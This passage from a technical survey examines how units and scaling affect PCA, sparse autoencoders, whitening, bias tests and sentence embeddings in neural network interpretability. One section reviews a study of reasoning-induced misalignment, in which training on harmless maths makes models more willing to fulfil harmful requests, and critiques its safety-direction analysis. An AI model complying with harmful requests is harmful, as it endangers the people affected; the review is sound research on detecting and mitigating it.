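(x₁ − x̂₁)²/σ₁² + (x₂ − x̂₂)²/σ₂² + …

An error of one standard deviation then counts equally in every feature. For activations, the choice between covariance and correlation PCA can follow from which transformations the network's weights can absorb. In a residual stream with RMS normalisation, covariance PCA gives the same shares of variance for every rotated copy of a model, while correlation PCA may not. For ReLU outputs, correlation PCA gives the same shares for every rescaled copy, while covariance PCA may not. For the values inside an attention head, neither is guaranteed to give the same shares across equivalent copies.

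Leznik proposes a more general form of PCA that is meant to combine scale invariance with respect for the features' variances. It solves

maximise Tr(WᵀΣW) subject to WᵀMW = I

where the columns of W are the components, the trace adds up their variances, and the matrix M determines which vectors count as having length one. The solutions satisfy Σw = λMw, and M = I gives ordinary PCA. If D rescales the features, Σ becomes DΣD. Leznik proves that all eigenvalues stay the same, and each w simply converts to D⁻¹w, exactly when M becomes DMD.

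The diagonal matrix of the features' variances, diag(Σ), meets this condition. With it, the eigenvalues for the ten army cadets were 1.911, 1.058 and 0.031 in both metric and imperial units, and the coefficients of the first component converted exactly. But these are the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix, because substituting w = diag(Σ)^(−1/2) u turns the equation into the ordinary eigenvalue problem for that matrix. The invariant method is therefore correlation PCA with its coefficients converted back to the original units, and Leznik's complaint that standardising makes every feature count equally applies to it too.

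Leznik's other choice is M = Σ^β, with β between 0 (ordinary PCA) and 1 (whitening). It replaces each eigenvalue λ by λ^(1−β), which compresses the differences between them. At β = 0.5, the cadets' largest eigenvalue was 8.71 in metric units and 13.89 in imperial ones, a factor of 1.6, compared with 2.5 for ordinary PCA. But Σ^β has the same eigenvectors as Σ, so for every β below 1 the method finds the same components as ordinary PCA, in the same order, and they rotate just as much when the units change. At β = 1 all eigenvalues equal 1 in any units, so they can't be used to rank the components.

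So the proposal still requires a choice between covariance and correlation PCA. It does show that an invariant method needs a matrix M that changes along with the units. The cadet example is enough to check the algebra, but not to determine which M suits a language model.

### Features of the activations and features of the model

Every choice of M so far comes from the statistics of the activations, which leave out how the network uses them.

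An MLP layer can approximate x² by applying ten ReLU functions to a single number x and combining the results with a weight vector w. The ten hidden values form a ten-dimensional activation, but the output depends on it only through its component along w. A PCA or SAE is trained on the hidden values without w, so it will generally return other directions. These are features of the activations, because they help describe how the activations are distributed, but they are not features of the model. The gradient of the output with respect to the hidden values is w, which suggests that gradients could supply the missing information.

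A dictionary can also capture the right information but divide it differently from how the model uses it. Suppose a model represents red and blue squares and circles, and later layers use colour and shape separately. An SAE can have one entry for "red square", or one for "red" and one for "square". The first option needs only one active entry, so a sparsity penalty will favour it, whatever the later layers do. Similarly, if a model's inputs lie on a complicated curve that the model doesn't use, its activations may still trace the curve, and a reader of the decomposition can mistake the curve for a discovery about the model.

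One good reply is that the colour example depends on each input containing one colour and one shape. If three of each are present in every combination, the combined dictionary needs nine active entries and the separate one needs six, so sparsity favours the separate one. Another is that it is unclear how much harm a wrong division does, since someone who learns that a model represents red squares has learned something true, even if the model stores the colour and the shape separately. But the network's raw coordinates are also a complete and true description, and nobody finds them sufficient.

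Researchers can also test a feature by changing it and watching the outputs. This shows whether the model ignores the feature, but it can't reveal features that nobody thought to test. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Representation biases* that researchers usually use tools like PCA, regression or clustering to choose which features to test. Toy examples can't settle how often this matters. Networks trained to compute known features provide better evidence.

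### Two features with the same role and different variances

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained a four-layer MLP to output two features of a list of 32 zeros and ones. The easy feature was the value of a single input, and the hard one was whether four other inputs contained an odd number of ones. The remaining inputs were noise. The network learned to output both features perfectly on new data.

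In the last hidden layer, both features have the same role, since the network only has to read each of them out with a linear classifier. In their 2025 paper, Lampinen and colleagues predicted this layer's activations from each feature's value. They found that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one around 5%.

PCA then gives a misleading picture. Activations plotted on the first two components form two clean clusters according to the easy feature, and the hard feature is barely visible. When the researchers kept only these two components, the network identified the easy feature perfectly, but its accuracy on the hard one was at chance. The network needed at least four components to identify the hard feature better than chance.

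They also pushed activations along the direction that separates the two values of a feature. This flipped the network's answer for that feature, and only an extremely large push also affected its answer for the other. The hard feature needed a smaller push, as expected if its scale is small and its readout is correspondingly sensitive. Stretching the hard feature by a factor of about three, and undoing the stretch in the output weights, would give the two features roughly equal variances without changing any predictions.

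Training produces these unequal scales partly because of the order in which features are learned. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the network on the hard feature first, the gap narrowed, although the easy feature still dominated. The gap also arises because a network can compute a nonlinear feature through several different intermediate steps, and the variance from those steps doesn't count towards the feature itself. When the researchers trained the hard feature first and also counted the variance from all patterns of its four inputs, the gap vanished. Frequency also had an effect, as a feature present in 10% of the training examples took up less variance than an equally difficult one present in half of them.

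Simple features do not always have too much variance, so a correction that assumes they do would sometimes be wrong. In one experiment, image networks with residual connections represented shape more strongly than colour, even though they learned colour first. MLPs trained with dropout and the Adam optimiser ended up slightly favouring the hard feature at moderate dropout rates.

Variance still affects what is learned in further training, even where it reveals little about the existing computation. When the researchers trained new classifiers on the finished activations, with a label that both features predicted equally well, the classifiers relied more on the easy feature if both were highly predictive. In the later paper, Lampinen and colleagues give another reason not to ignore variance. A network with two outputs can use only two dimensions of its last hidden layer, so treating all dimensions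 equally would mostly amplify noise.

### Where scale enters the loss of a sparse autoencoder

SAEs are more flexible than PCA, because their directions need not be at right angles and can outnumber the coordinates. A standard SAE computes

f = ReLU(Wₑx + bₑ) and x̂ = W_d f + b_d

where f lists how strongly each dictionary entry is active and the columns of W_d, the decoder vectors, are the directions in the dictionary. Training minimises

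‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term is the error that PCA minimises, and Lampinen and colleagues note that it gives SAEs the same bias towards high-variance features. The second term, an L1 penalty, keeps most entries inactive.

The penalty grows in proportion to a feature's scale and the error grows with its square, so the balance between them depends on the units. Suppose an activation contains a single feature of strength a, and the dictionary has a matching decoder vector of length one. The SAE then minimises (a − f)² + λf over the coefficient f, which gives f = a − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 1, a feature of strength 10 comes out as 9.5, one of strength 1 comes out as 0.5, and one of strength 0.4 does not appear. A change of units can therefore determine whether the dictionary contains a feature.

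Even a common factor makes a difference, although it leaves cosines and principal components unchanged. If all activations grow by a factor c and the dictionary entries grow with them, an error E and a penalty λS become

c²E + λcS = c²(E + (λ/c)S)

so making the activations ten times larger weakens the penalty tenfold relative to the error. A TopK SAE avoids this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest entries of f for each activation. Separate factors for separate features still affect its error term.

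Doubling a decoder vector and halving its entry in f leaves the reconstruction unchanged but halves the penalty for that entry. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes the underlying problem, which is that smaller values lower the penalty even when the same entries are active. Developers therefore often fix every decoder vector at length one, as *From Approximation to Emergence* mentions. This prevents training from lowering the penalty through such rescaling, but the constraint also depends on the scale because it uses Euclidean length in the current units.

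Researchers prepare the inputs to SAEs in different ways. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) normalises the activations by their mean and standard deviation and measures the training error in those units. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) only subtracts the mean. The size of the error then depends on the scale of the activations, so the researchers preferred to report explained variance, which was 0.9978. Dividing the error by the total variance removes a common scale factor, but it doesn't correct for one feature being much larger than the rest, in which case explained variance can be very misleading.

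### When one component has nearly all the variance

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied that situation in ten language models. In the middle layers, the first principal component (PC1) accounts for 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the residual stream, because a few tokens have enormous values in a few coordinates. If PC1 has a share p of the variance, the unexplained share of the total splits into two parts:

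U_total = p · U_PC1 + (1 − p) · U_rest

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) reconstruct the first principal component (PC1) almost perfectly, so nearly all of their error lies outside it. If PC1 accounts for a share p of the total variance, the unexplained share of the variance outside PC1 is about 1/(1 − p) times the reported unexplained share of the total. In Qwen-2.5-7B, TopK SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained.

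The size of the discrepancy depends on the scale and on the choice of tokens. OpenAI trained its GPT-2 SAEs on activations it had normalised token by token. For one of them, the unexplained share outside PC1 is 1.03 times the total unexplained share in the normalised units, but 10.9 times in the original units. In Llama-3.1-8B, leaving out the first position of each text lowers PC1's share from 97% to 3%. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the same omission leaves it at 99.7%.

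PC1 also affects which features look important. Delisle and Tan trained several SAEs with different random seeds and measured a dictionary entry's importance by how much the language model's predictions worsened without it. They counted an entry as shared if another SAE had a decoder vector with a cosine of at least 0.7 to it. In the five most affected models, 5–11% of the 50 most important entries were shared, compared with 47–63% of the whole dictionary.

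The loss explains this, because a TopK SAE can rebuild PC1 with the same error from one entry that points along it or from several that point partly along it and cancel each other elsewhere, so each run ends up with a different set. An L1 penalty favours the single entry, because an entry at an angle θ to PC1 contributes only cos θ per unit of activation and has to be more active to contribute the same amount. When Delisle and Tan added this penalty to the TopK loss for GPT-2, sharing among the top 50 rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, while sparsity and reconstruction outside PC1 changed by less than 1%. Entries that all point towards PC1 would have high cosines anyway, but the mean cosine of the matched vectors still rose from 0.165 to 0.831 after PC1 was removed from them. The penalty makes the dictionary reproducible here because it depends on size, although that dependence is a problem when units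 are arbitrary.

Their main remedy is to subtract the first principal component (PC1) before training the sparse autoencoder and add it back to the output. This raised sharing among the top 50 entries from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5% in the affected models. It also reduced the error outside PC1 in every model tested, by 0.8% to 33.9%.

The PCA behind these findings used the activations' original units, but Delisle and Tan also tried other scalings. Normalising each token's activation hardly changed the error outside PC1 in GPT-2 and Pythia-1.4B, while a version of it in Qwen-2.5-7B raised the unexplained share from 0.32 to 0.47. They also tested rescaling directly with a crosscoder, an SAE that rebuilds two sets of activations from one set of dictionary entries. Given two identical copies of Pythia-1.4B's activations, it left 37% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained. Doubling PC1 in the second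 copy, which adds no information and leaves all other directions unchanged, raised this to 45%. With PC1 removed from the reconstruction task, the error was lower, but doubling PC1 still raised it from 28% to 31%.

### Training on whitened activations

If unequal variances cause these problems, one could equalise the variances before training. Sarawatula and Klindt (2025), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, whitened the activations of a middle layer in Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, then trained SAEs of two sizes at several levels of sparsity. They compared these with SAEs trained on the original activations, using SAEBench, a standard set of tests. Higher scores are better in every row.

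| Average score | L1 penalty | L1 penalty, whitened | TopK | TopK, whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model's predictions with rebuilt activations | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.990 | 0.968 |
| Explained variance | 0.813 | 0.772 | 0.837 | 0.794 |
| Detecting a concept from one dictionary entry | 0.757 | 0.812 | 0.754 | 0.809 |
| Removing a spurious correlation | 0.176 | 0.271 | 0.311 | 0.304 |
| Affecting only the targeted class | 0.021 | 0.098 | 0.141 | 0.152 |

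Reconstruction became slightly worse and concept detection improved by about five percentage points for both kinds of SAE. In the last two rows, Sarawatula and Klindt highlight gains of 54% and 372% for the SAEs with an L1 penalty, but these SAEs started from low scores and remained below the TopK SAEs without whitening. The changes for TopK were not statistically significant. The L1 comparison also uses the same values of λ before and after whitening. As the calculation with the factor c showed, the same λ can be a stronger or weaker penalty in new units, so some of the gain may come from a different number of active entries. Concept detection also improved for TopK, which fixes that number, so this improvement is the most convincing result in the table.

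These SAEs still partly depend on the original scale of the activations, despite the whitening. Sarawatula and Klindt apply the penalty in whitened units but convert the output back to the original units before they compute the error. The error is therefore a weighted sum of the squared errors in whitened units, with the original variances as weights, so high-variance directions still count for more. The researchers want to measure faithfulness to the model's real activations, which is reasonable, but this leaves open how an SAE would perform if both the penalty and the error used whitened units.

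Delisle and Tan tried whitening on four models. The unexplained share outside PC1 fell from 0.323 to 0.196 in Qwen-2.5-7B, and by much less in GPT-2 and Pythia-1.4B. In Gemma-2-2B it rose slightly, from 0.198 to 0.200. Only Qwen's predictions clearly improved.

Even the Qwen result may reflect PC1 more than whitening. To avoid dividing by tiny variances, Delisle and Tan added a ten-thousandth of the largest variance to each one. PC1 is so dominant in Qwen that the variances of all the other directions sum to only about a dozen times that amount, so at most a dozen or so of the remaining 3,583 can come anywhere near equal variance. The procedure therefore mainly shrinks PC1, which would explain why just removing PC1 gave nearly the same unexplained share, 0.201.

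### Measuring the sparsity of a computation

Scale also matters when researchers use SAEs to study how a network computes some features from others. In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained one SAE on the input of an MLP block and another on its output. They computed the Jacobian, the matrix whose entry Jᵢⱼ is the rate at which output feature i changes with input feature j. An extra penalty on the absolute values of these entries encourages each output feature to depend on only a few input features.

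Farnik and colleagues measured sparsity by counting the share of Jacobian entries above fixed thresholds such as 0.01. By this measure, Jacobians were much sparser in trained language models than in the same models with random weights, which they take as a sign that models learn sparse computation.

But suppose training only multiplied the block's output by a small constant. Every entry of the Jacobian would shrink and fewer would pass the threshold, so the computation would look sparser even though its structure was the same. A measure that doesn't change when every entry is multiplied by the same constant avoids this problem. One candidate is the L1/L2 ratio, the sum of the entries' absolute values divided by the square root of the sum of their squares. It is lowest when only one entry is nonzero.

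This doesn't help if the scale of only one feature changes. For example, suppose a Jacobian with two input features and two output features has entries of 0.02 and 0.005 for each input feature. Half of the entries exceed 0.01, and the L1/L2 ratio is 1.71. If the first input feature shrinks to a quarter of its size and the block's first weight matrix compensates, the block still computes the same outputs, but the entries for that feature become 0.08 and 0.02. Three quarters of the entries now exceed 0.01, so the computation looks less sparse by that measure, but it looks sparser by the L1/L2 ratio, which falls to 1.47.

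This could happen at the input of an MLP block, because the weights there can absorb a separate factor for each coordinate. Counting the entries above a fixed threshold therefore can't distinguish sparser connections from smaller numbers. This doesn't prove that the difference between trained and random models is an artefact, and Farnik and colleagues have other evidence that their Jacobians describe the computation well. In 97.7% of the pairs they sampled, the Jacobian entry almost exactly predicted the effect of a large change to the input feature. Multiplying each entry by the standard deviation of its input feature and dividing by that of its output feature would cancel both units, if the SAEs still find the same features after rescaling.

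## Whitening: the method, its costs and the findings it changes

Results from standardised features still depend on the choice of axes. Whitening removes this dependence too, so cosines and distances between whitened vectors stay the same under every invertible linear map. But they depend on the dataset used to estimate the covariance matrix, and the estimate needs a lot of data.

### The recipe and its variants

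Whitening takes three steps:

1. Subtract the mean μ of a reference dataset from each activation x.
2. Estimate the covariance matrix Σ from the same dataset.
3. Multiply by a matrix W for which WᵀW = Σ⁻¹. The whitened activation is z = W(x − μ).

The covariance matrix of z is WΣWᵀ. The condition on W means that Σ = W⁻¹W⁻ᵀ, so WΣWᵀ is the identity matrix, as whitening requires.

More than one matrix meets the condition. If W does, so does QW for any rotation Q, because (QW)ᵀQW = WᵀQᵀQW = WᵀW. *Optimal Whitening and Decorrelation* (Kessy, Lewin and Strimmer, 2015) compares the usual choices. In the decomposition Σ = UΛUᵀ, the columns of U are the principal components and the diagonal entries of Λ are their variances.

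- PCA whitening, W = Λ^(−1/2)Uᵀ, expresses an activation in principal components and divides each component by its standard deviation.
- ZCA whitening, W = UΛ^(−1/2)Uᵀ = Σ^(−1/2), does the same and then rotates the result back to the original axes.
- Cholesky whitening, W = Lᵀ, uses the lower triangular matrix L for which LLᵀ = Σ⁻¹. Each new coordinate mixes one feature with the features after it in the list, so the result depends on their order.

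Of the whitening methods, ZCA changes the data least, as measured by squared distance. *Improving STDP-based Visual Feature Learning with Whitening* (2020) notes that an image remains recognisable after ZCA whitening but not after PCA whitening. Kessy and colleagues tested the methods on four measurements from each of 150 iris flowers. The average correlation between the whitened variables and their originals was 0.77 under ZCA and 0.47 under PCA.

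In the example of friendliness and length, the response (1, 1) becomes (1.15, 0) under PCA whitening, (0.82, 0.82) under ZCA and (0.58, 1.00) under Cholesky. All three vectors have norm 1.15, and because the variants differ only by a rotation, they give the same cosines and distances for any data. The choice of variant affects only results about single coordinates. Even ZCA's coordinates depend on the units, because ZCA keeps the whitened data close to the original data in Euclidean distance. If length is measured in tens of words, ZCA turns the same response into (0.62, 0.97). Kessy and colleagues therefore recommend standardising the features first and applying ZCA to the correlation matrix, which gives (0.82, 0.82) in both units.

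### Why the coordinates cancel

Let u and v be two displacements, such as differences between activations or deviations from the mean. The dot product of their whitened versions is

(Wu)·(Wv) = uᵀWᵀWv = uᵀΣ⁻¹v

An invertible map A turns u into Au and v into Av. It turns the covariance matrix into AΣAᵀ, so the new product is

(Au)ᵀ(AΣAᵀ)⁻¹(Av) = uᵀAᵀA⁻ᵀΣ⁻¹A⁻¹Av = uᵀΣ⁻¹v

A cosine consists of three such products, uᵀΣ⁻¹v in the numerator and uᵀΣ⁻¹u and vᵀΣ⁻¹v under the roots, so it doesn't change either.

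Earlier, switching from hundreds to tens of words changed the cosine between (1, 1) and (1, −1) from 0 to −0.98, but the whitened cosine is 0 in both units. Less intuitively, one extra point of friendliness, (1, 0), and a hundred extra words, (0, 1), have a raw cosine of 0 in any units but a whitened cosine of −0.5. This is because friendly responses in this dataset tend to be long. A response that is friendlier than average but of average length is short for its friendliness, so it deviates from the usual pattern in the opposite direction to a response that is long but not friendly.

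Readout vectors need a different inner product, because A turns w into A⁻ᵀw. The product that stays the same is wᵀΣw′:

(A⁻ᵀw)ᵀ(AΣAᵀ)(A⁻ᵀw′) = wᵀA⁻¹AΣAᵀA⁻ᵀw′ = wᵀΣw′

This number is the covariance of the scores w·h and w′·h over the reference dataset, and the corresponding cosine is their Pearson correlation. For the readout vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), the cosine is +0.5, the correlation between friendliness and length. If (1, 0) and (0, 1) are displacements instead, their whitened cosine is −0.5, so an analyst who confuses readout vectors with displacements can get the wrong sign.

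Together, the two rules show that Σ⁻¹ converts a displacement into a readout vector. This is compatible with Yao and colleagues' proof that no fixed rule can do so consistently under all invertible maps, because the analyst re-estimates Σ in the new coordinates. The conversion also explains a step in ROME, a method for editing a fact stored in a model's weights. ROME multiplies an activation by the inverse of an (uncentred) covariance matrix. In *Covariance, Whitening, and the SVD*, a guide to where whitening appears in interpretability research, Feucht (2026) asks why the inverse occurs only once, with no step that undoes the whitening. One inverse is enough because the edit adds a new readout vector to a weight matrix, and multiplying an activation by Σ⁻¹ once produces such a vector.

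Whitening also makes parts of the activations that are at right angles uncorrelated over the sample. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) split each final activation into a part along a chosen direction and a remainder at right angles to it in whitened space. They treated the two parts as fully independent and combined every first part with every remainder, which turned n samples into n² artificial ones. If they had used right angles in the original space, the parts could have been strongly correlated and the artificial activations unrealistic.

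### Noise, reference data and sample size

Like standardising, whitening can magnify noise in directions that barely vary. It multiplies a principal component with a standard deviation of 0.01 by 100. Feucht suggests treating very small variances as zero. *Zipfian Whitening* (2024) adds that training often leaves the vectors of rare words far from their final values, so dividing by small variances is risky. *ACE* (2026), a paper on recommender systems built on language-model embeddings, objects that full whitening removes every difference in spread between directions, and makes the strength of the whitening adjustable.

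Whitened cosines also change with the reference dataset. Suppose an analyst estimates Σ from replies to complaints, where friendly replies tend to be short and the correlation between friendliness and length is −0.5. The whitened cosine between (1, 0) and (0, 1) is then +0.5 instead of −0.5. The cosine changes even though the units are the same, because whitening measures a deviation against what is usual in the reference data.

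The choice of reference sentences can have a large effect. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *USTCCTSU at SemEval-2024 Task 1*, used a multilingual language model to judge how closely two sentences are related. They left the model's weights alone, so their reference sentences affected only the mean and the whitening matrix. For Spanish, the rank correlation with human ratings was 0.591 without whitening. It rose to 0.638 when they whitened with sentences from all the other available languages, and to 0.689, about twice the gain, when they used only Kinyarwanda and Indonesian.

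The number of samples matters as well. An estimate of Σ from n activations has rank at most n − 1, so with fewer samples than dimensions it has no inverse. Whitening only the directions in which the samples vary doesn't help. Let X be the centred data matrix, with a row for each sample and the singular value decomposition X = USVᵀ. As the formula in *ACE* shows, whitening removes S and leaves U, up to a rotation and a constant. If the n samples are otherwise independent, the products between the rows of U are the entries of

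UUᵀ = I − (1/n)11ᵀ

where 1 is a column of ones. All entries off the diagonal are equal, so every pair of samples has the cosine −1/(n − 1). A hundred sentences in a space of 4,096 dimensions would all have a cosine of −0.01 with each other, whatever they were about.

Whitening needs many more samples than dimensions. Suppose the true variance is 1 in every direction. With n samples and a large number of dimensions d, the estimated variances range from about (1 − √(d/n))² to (1 + √(d/n))². That is 0.09 to 2.9 with twice as many samples as dimensions, and 0.47 to 1.7 with ten times as many. Whitening scales up directions with low estimated variance, so the directions whose variance was most underestimated receive the most weight.

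The usual fix is to add a small multiple of the identity matrix and invert Σ + εI. This makes the inverse exist and limits how far it can magnify a small variance, but it breaks the invariance. If a map A transforms the data, the cancellation in the proof requires A(Σ + εI)Aᵀ, which equals AΣAᵀ + εAAᵀ, but the analyst computes AΣAᵀ + εI. The two are equal only if AAᵀ = I, meaning A is a rotation or reflection. In the example, with ε = 0.1, the whitened cosine between the friendliness and length axes is −0.48 when length is measured in tens of words, −0.45 in hundreds and −0.14 in thousands. Without ε, it is −0.5 in all three units. Another common fix, keeping only the largest principal components, also depends on the units, because changing the units changes the components.

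An analyst can choose a regularisation that keeps the invariance needed for a given layer. Setting ε to a fixed fraction of the average variance preserves whitened cosines under rotations and rescaling by a common factor. In a residual stream with RMS normalisation, the weights can absorb only those changes, so no needed invariance is lost. For ReLU outputs, where each unit can have its own scale, the analyst can instead add a fixed fraction of each feature's own variance to the diagonal of Σ. This preserves whitened cosines under separate rescalings but not under rotations.

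### Tests for word associations

The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) measures social bias in a model's word vectors. The score of each word in a group, such as a list of names, is its average cosine with pleasant words minus its average cosine with unpleasant words. The effect size d is the difference between two groups' average scores, divided by the standard deviation of the scores over both groups. To get a p-value, an analyst randomly reassigns the words to the two groups many times and counts how often the difference is larger than the observed one.

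*Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (Ono, Ross and Saiki, 2026) ran ten standard tests on seven models before and after ZCA whitening. The models were GloVe and word2vec, which have one fixed vector per word; BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2; and two SimCSE models, which are versions of BERT and RoBERTa trained further for cosine comparison. In some of these models, the raw vectors are strongly anisotropic, meaning that most vectors point in similar directions. In GPT-2, the average cosine between two random vectors was 0.997 before whitening and 0.001 after.

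In 48 of the 70 combinations of model and test, whitening did not change whether the result was significant at the 5% level. Of these, 32 were significant both with and without whitening, and 16 were significant in neither case. Twelve other effects lost significance after whitening, and ten gained it.

| Subject of the tests | Combinations | Significant before | Vanished | Appeared | Significant after |
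|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasantness of flowers, insects, instruments and weapons | 14 | 10 | 1 | 4 | 13 |
| Race | 21 | 17 | 8 | 0 | 9 |
| Gender | 21 | 11 | 2 | 3 | 12 |
| Illness | 7 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Age | 7 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| All | 70 | 44 | 12 | 10 | 42 |

The total falls only from 44 to 42, although 22 individual results change. Eight of the race effects, nearly half, vanish and no new ones appear. These eight changes are not independent, however, because all three race tests compare European-American with African-American names. The count of changed results also omits some large changes. GPT-2's association of mathematics with male terms and the arts with female ones went from −0.58 to +0.69, but Ono and colleagues classify it as stable because neither value was significant.

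Whether the whitened results are more accurate depends on the model. For GPT-2, whitening raised the rank correlation between cosines and human judgements of word relatedness from 0.263 to 0.620, so the model's raw cosines were a poor basis for a bias test. For the two SimCSE models, whitening did not significantly change agreement with human judgements about words, and it lowered agreement about sentences by 0.055 and 0.034.

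The pleasantness tests provide another check, since people reliably associate instruments with pleasant words and weapons with unpleasant ones. The raw vectors of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 showed no significant association, but the whitened ones did. Ono and colleagues take this as a sign that anisotropy had hidden a real effect. By the same reasoning, whitening damaged the SimCSE version of RoBERTa, where the association fell from 1.47 to 0.15.

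They chose ZCA because it alters the vectors least, but PCA or Cholesky whitening would have produced the same scores because WEAT uses only cosines. Other choices could matter more. They estimated Σ from up to 100,000 samples of Wikipedia text, which is ample for vectors with at most 768 entries. But for the five transformer models, the samples were sentences, while the tests used word vectors averaged over up to 20 contexts. They set ε to 0.001 throughout, which is a different fraction of the variance in each model. They did not test other reference texts or values of ε, or separate the effect of subtracting the mean from that of whitening. Their advice to report raw and whitened results side by side is sensible, particularly because someone could otherwise choose whichever version shows less bias.

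### Reasoning and safety directions

Training a language model on harmless mathematics and programming problems sometimes makes it more willing to fulfil harmful requests. In *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) looked for an explanation in the activations of two Qwen2.5 models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters. At each layer, they computed a safety direction, which is the average activation after a refusal minus the average after compliance, over 520 harmful requests. They computed a reasoning direction in the same way from correct and incorrect solutions to mathematics and science problems, then measured the whitened cosine between the two directions.

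In the 3B model, it starts at +0.47 in the first layer, turns negative at the eleventh, reaches about −0.23 in the late layers and ends at −0.03. In the 7B model, it falls from +0.26 to −0.75 in the second-to-last layer. Zhu and colleagues conclude that improving a model's reasoning pushes its activations away from safe behaviour.

Both directions are displacements, so Σ⁻¹ is the right inner product. The difficulty is the estimate of Σ, for which they used 600 prompts. The 3B model's activations have 2,048 dimensions and the 7B model's have 3,584. At least 1,449 dimensions of the smaller model and 2,985 of the larger one therefore have an estimated variance of exactly zero. Zhu and colleagues added ε = 0.001 to make the matrix invertible. Let rᵢ and sᵢ be the components of the two directions along the i-th principal component of the prompts, with variance λᵢ, and let r₀ and s₀ be the parts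 at right angles to all of these components. The whitened product is then

r₁s₁/(λ₁ + ε) + r₂s₂/(λ₂ + ε) + … + (r₀·s₀)/ε

The last term has a weight of 1/ε = 1,000, while a principal component with variance 1 has a weight of about 1. If all the components had that variance, the last term would count as much as all the others combined even if it contained only a thousandth of each direction's squared length. It could easily contain that much, because the two directions come from activations at the end of complete answers, while the 600 prompts contain no answers. The result could then be mostly an ordinary Euclidean cosine in dimensions about which the prompts contain no information.

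Zhu and colleagues note that the condition number of the regularised matrix stays below 400,000, so a computer can invert the matrix accurately. This bound does not show that the matrix is a good estimate of the covariance.

A raw cosine for each layer would help, but the paper reports only whitened cosines. Raw cosines also matter for the paper's explanation, because it measures how far training moves an activation along the safety direction S by taking the dot product of the change with S, and so uses S as a readout vector. For a step along the reasoning direction, that product has the same sign as the raw cosine, but the whitened cosine can have the opposite sign. In the two-feature example, (1, 0) and (0.3, 1) have a raw cosine of 0.29 and a whitened cosine of −0.23. A negative whitened cosine means that a step along the reasoning direction lowers the score of a different readout vector,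 Σ⁻¹S.

The negative sign persists over 26 consecutive layers of the 3B model and 24 of the 7B model. Each layer adds to the same residual stream, so the layers aren't independent evidence, but the pattern seems unlikely to be pure accident. Zhu and colleagues also show that penalising movement along S during training lowers the share of harmful responses from 20.3% to 10.0% in the 3B model and from 25.3% to 11.3% in the 7B model, roughly where each was before training. This is good evidence that S matters for safety. But the penalty uses neither the reasoning direction nor Σ, so it can't confirm the whitened cosines. One could check the cosines with little compute by re-estimating Σ from the activations on a few hundred pages of text, including complete answers.

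### Sentence embeddings

Whitening has its longest record in sentence embeddings, the vectors that represent whole sentences in search and comparison. In 2021, Jianlin Su and colleagues proposed whitening to correct embeddings in which nearly all sentences looked alike. *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* (Shu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as PCA whitening, with the option of keeping only the first few coordinates.

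In *WhiteningBERT* (2021), whitening raised the average score on seven sentence-similarity tasks from 61.8 to 68.2 for BERT-large and from 39.4 to 67.6 for T5-large. *Just Rank* (2022) confirmed large gains on similarity tasks for whitening and related corrections, but found that they made no clear difference to other uses of the embeddings, or even did harm.

Forooghi, Sadeghi and Lu (2024), in *Whitening Not Recommended for Classification Tasks in LLMs*, tested eight models on seven classification datasets, averaging over five kinds of whitening. Whitening lowered accuracy in 55 of the 56 comparisons. Average accuracy fell from 79.5% to 76.3% for BERT, which has 768 dimensions, and from 81.5% to 66.2% for LLaMA, which has 4,096.

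A linear classifier with converted weights makes the same predictions on the whitened embeddings, so these losses must have occurred because the classifiers became harder to train or because Σ was close to having no inverse. The sample sizes suggest that the second cause contributed, since Forooghi and colleagues' algorithm estimates Σ from the same embeddings that it whitens. The three models with 4,096 dimensions lost 9 to 11 percentage points on the three datasets with more than 10,000 sentences, and 21 to 30 points on two smaller datasets, with 3,777 and 5,956 sentences.

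With 3,777 sentences in 4,096 dimensions, exact whitening would put all sentences at the same distance from each other and leave the classifier nothing to learn. One model still reached 72% there, so the whitening can't have been quite exact. BERT also lost about two points on the largest datasets, where it had more than ten sentences per dimension. Too small a sample probably explains a large part of the biggest losses, but it doesn't explain all of the losses.

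Forooghi and colleagues found that whitening helped BERT and LLaMA on similarity tasks but didn't help models further trained to compare sentences. They suspect that whitening works only before such training. This fits Ono and colleagues' results for SimCSE and Parupudi's finding that removing the dominant directions helps only encoders whose variance is highly concentrated. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) supports a trade-off in which similarity and retrieval benefit from evenly spread embeddings, while classification and clustering benefit from less even ones.

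Most recent successes are in retrieval. *Generative Giants, Retrieval Weaklings* (2025) reports consistent, substantial gains from adjusting the embeddings of models that process both images and text. Shu and colleagues used whitened embeddings to select training examples for a language model with 16 billion parameters, choosing the 3.5% of a pool of two million that most resembled the test questions. The resulting model averaged 83.96 on four benchmarks, compared with 83.25 for a model trained on the whole pool. Selecting by raw embeddings gave 82.60, hardly better than the 82.58 from random selection. Their method can also drop the coordinates with the least variance, so some of the gain may come from removing noise.

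Whitening can also compensate for a mistake elsewhere. *Fusion Embedding* (2026) trained an audio model to match the embeddings of a frozen text model. It only standardised each text coordinate, because full whitening would have mixed the coordinates, and users of such embeddings often keep just the first few. When the text model was given bare sentences, standardising raised the share of searches with the right result in the top ten from 47.5% to 59.0%. With the input format the text model was designed for, standardising raised that share only from 59.3% to 62.6%, so most of the original gain had come from compensating for the wrong format.

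### Testing whether a finding survives

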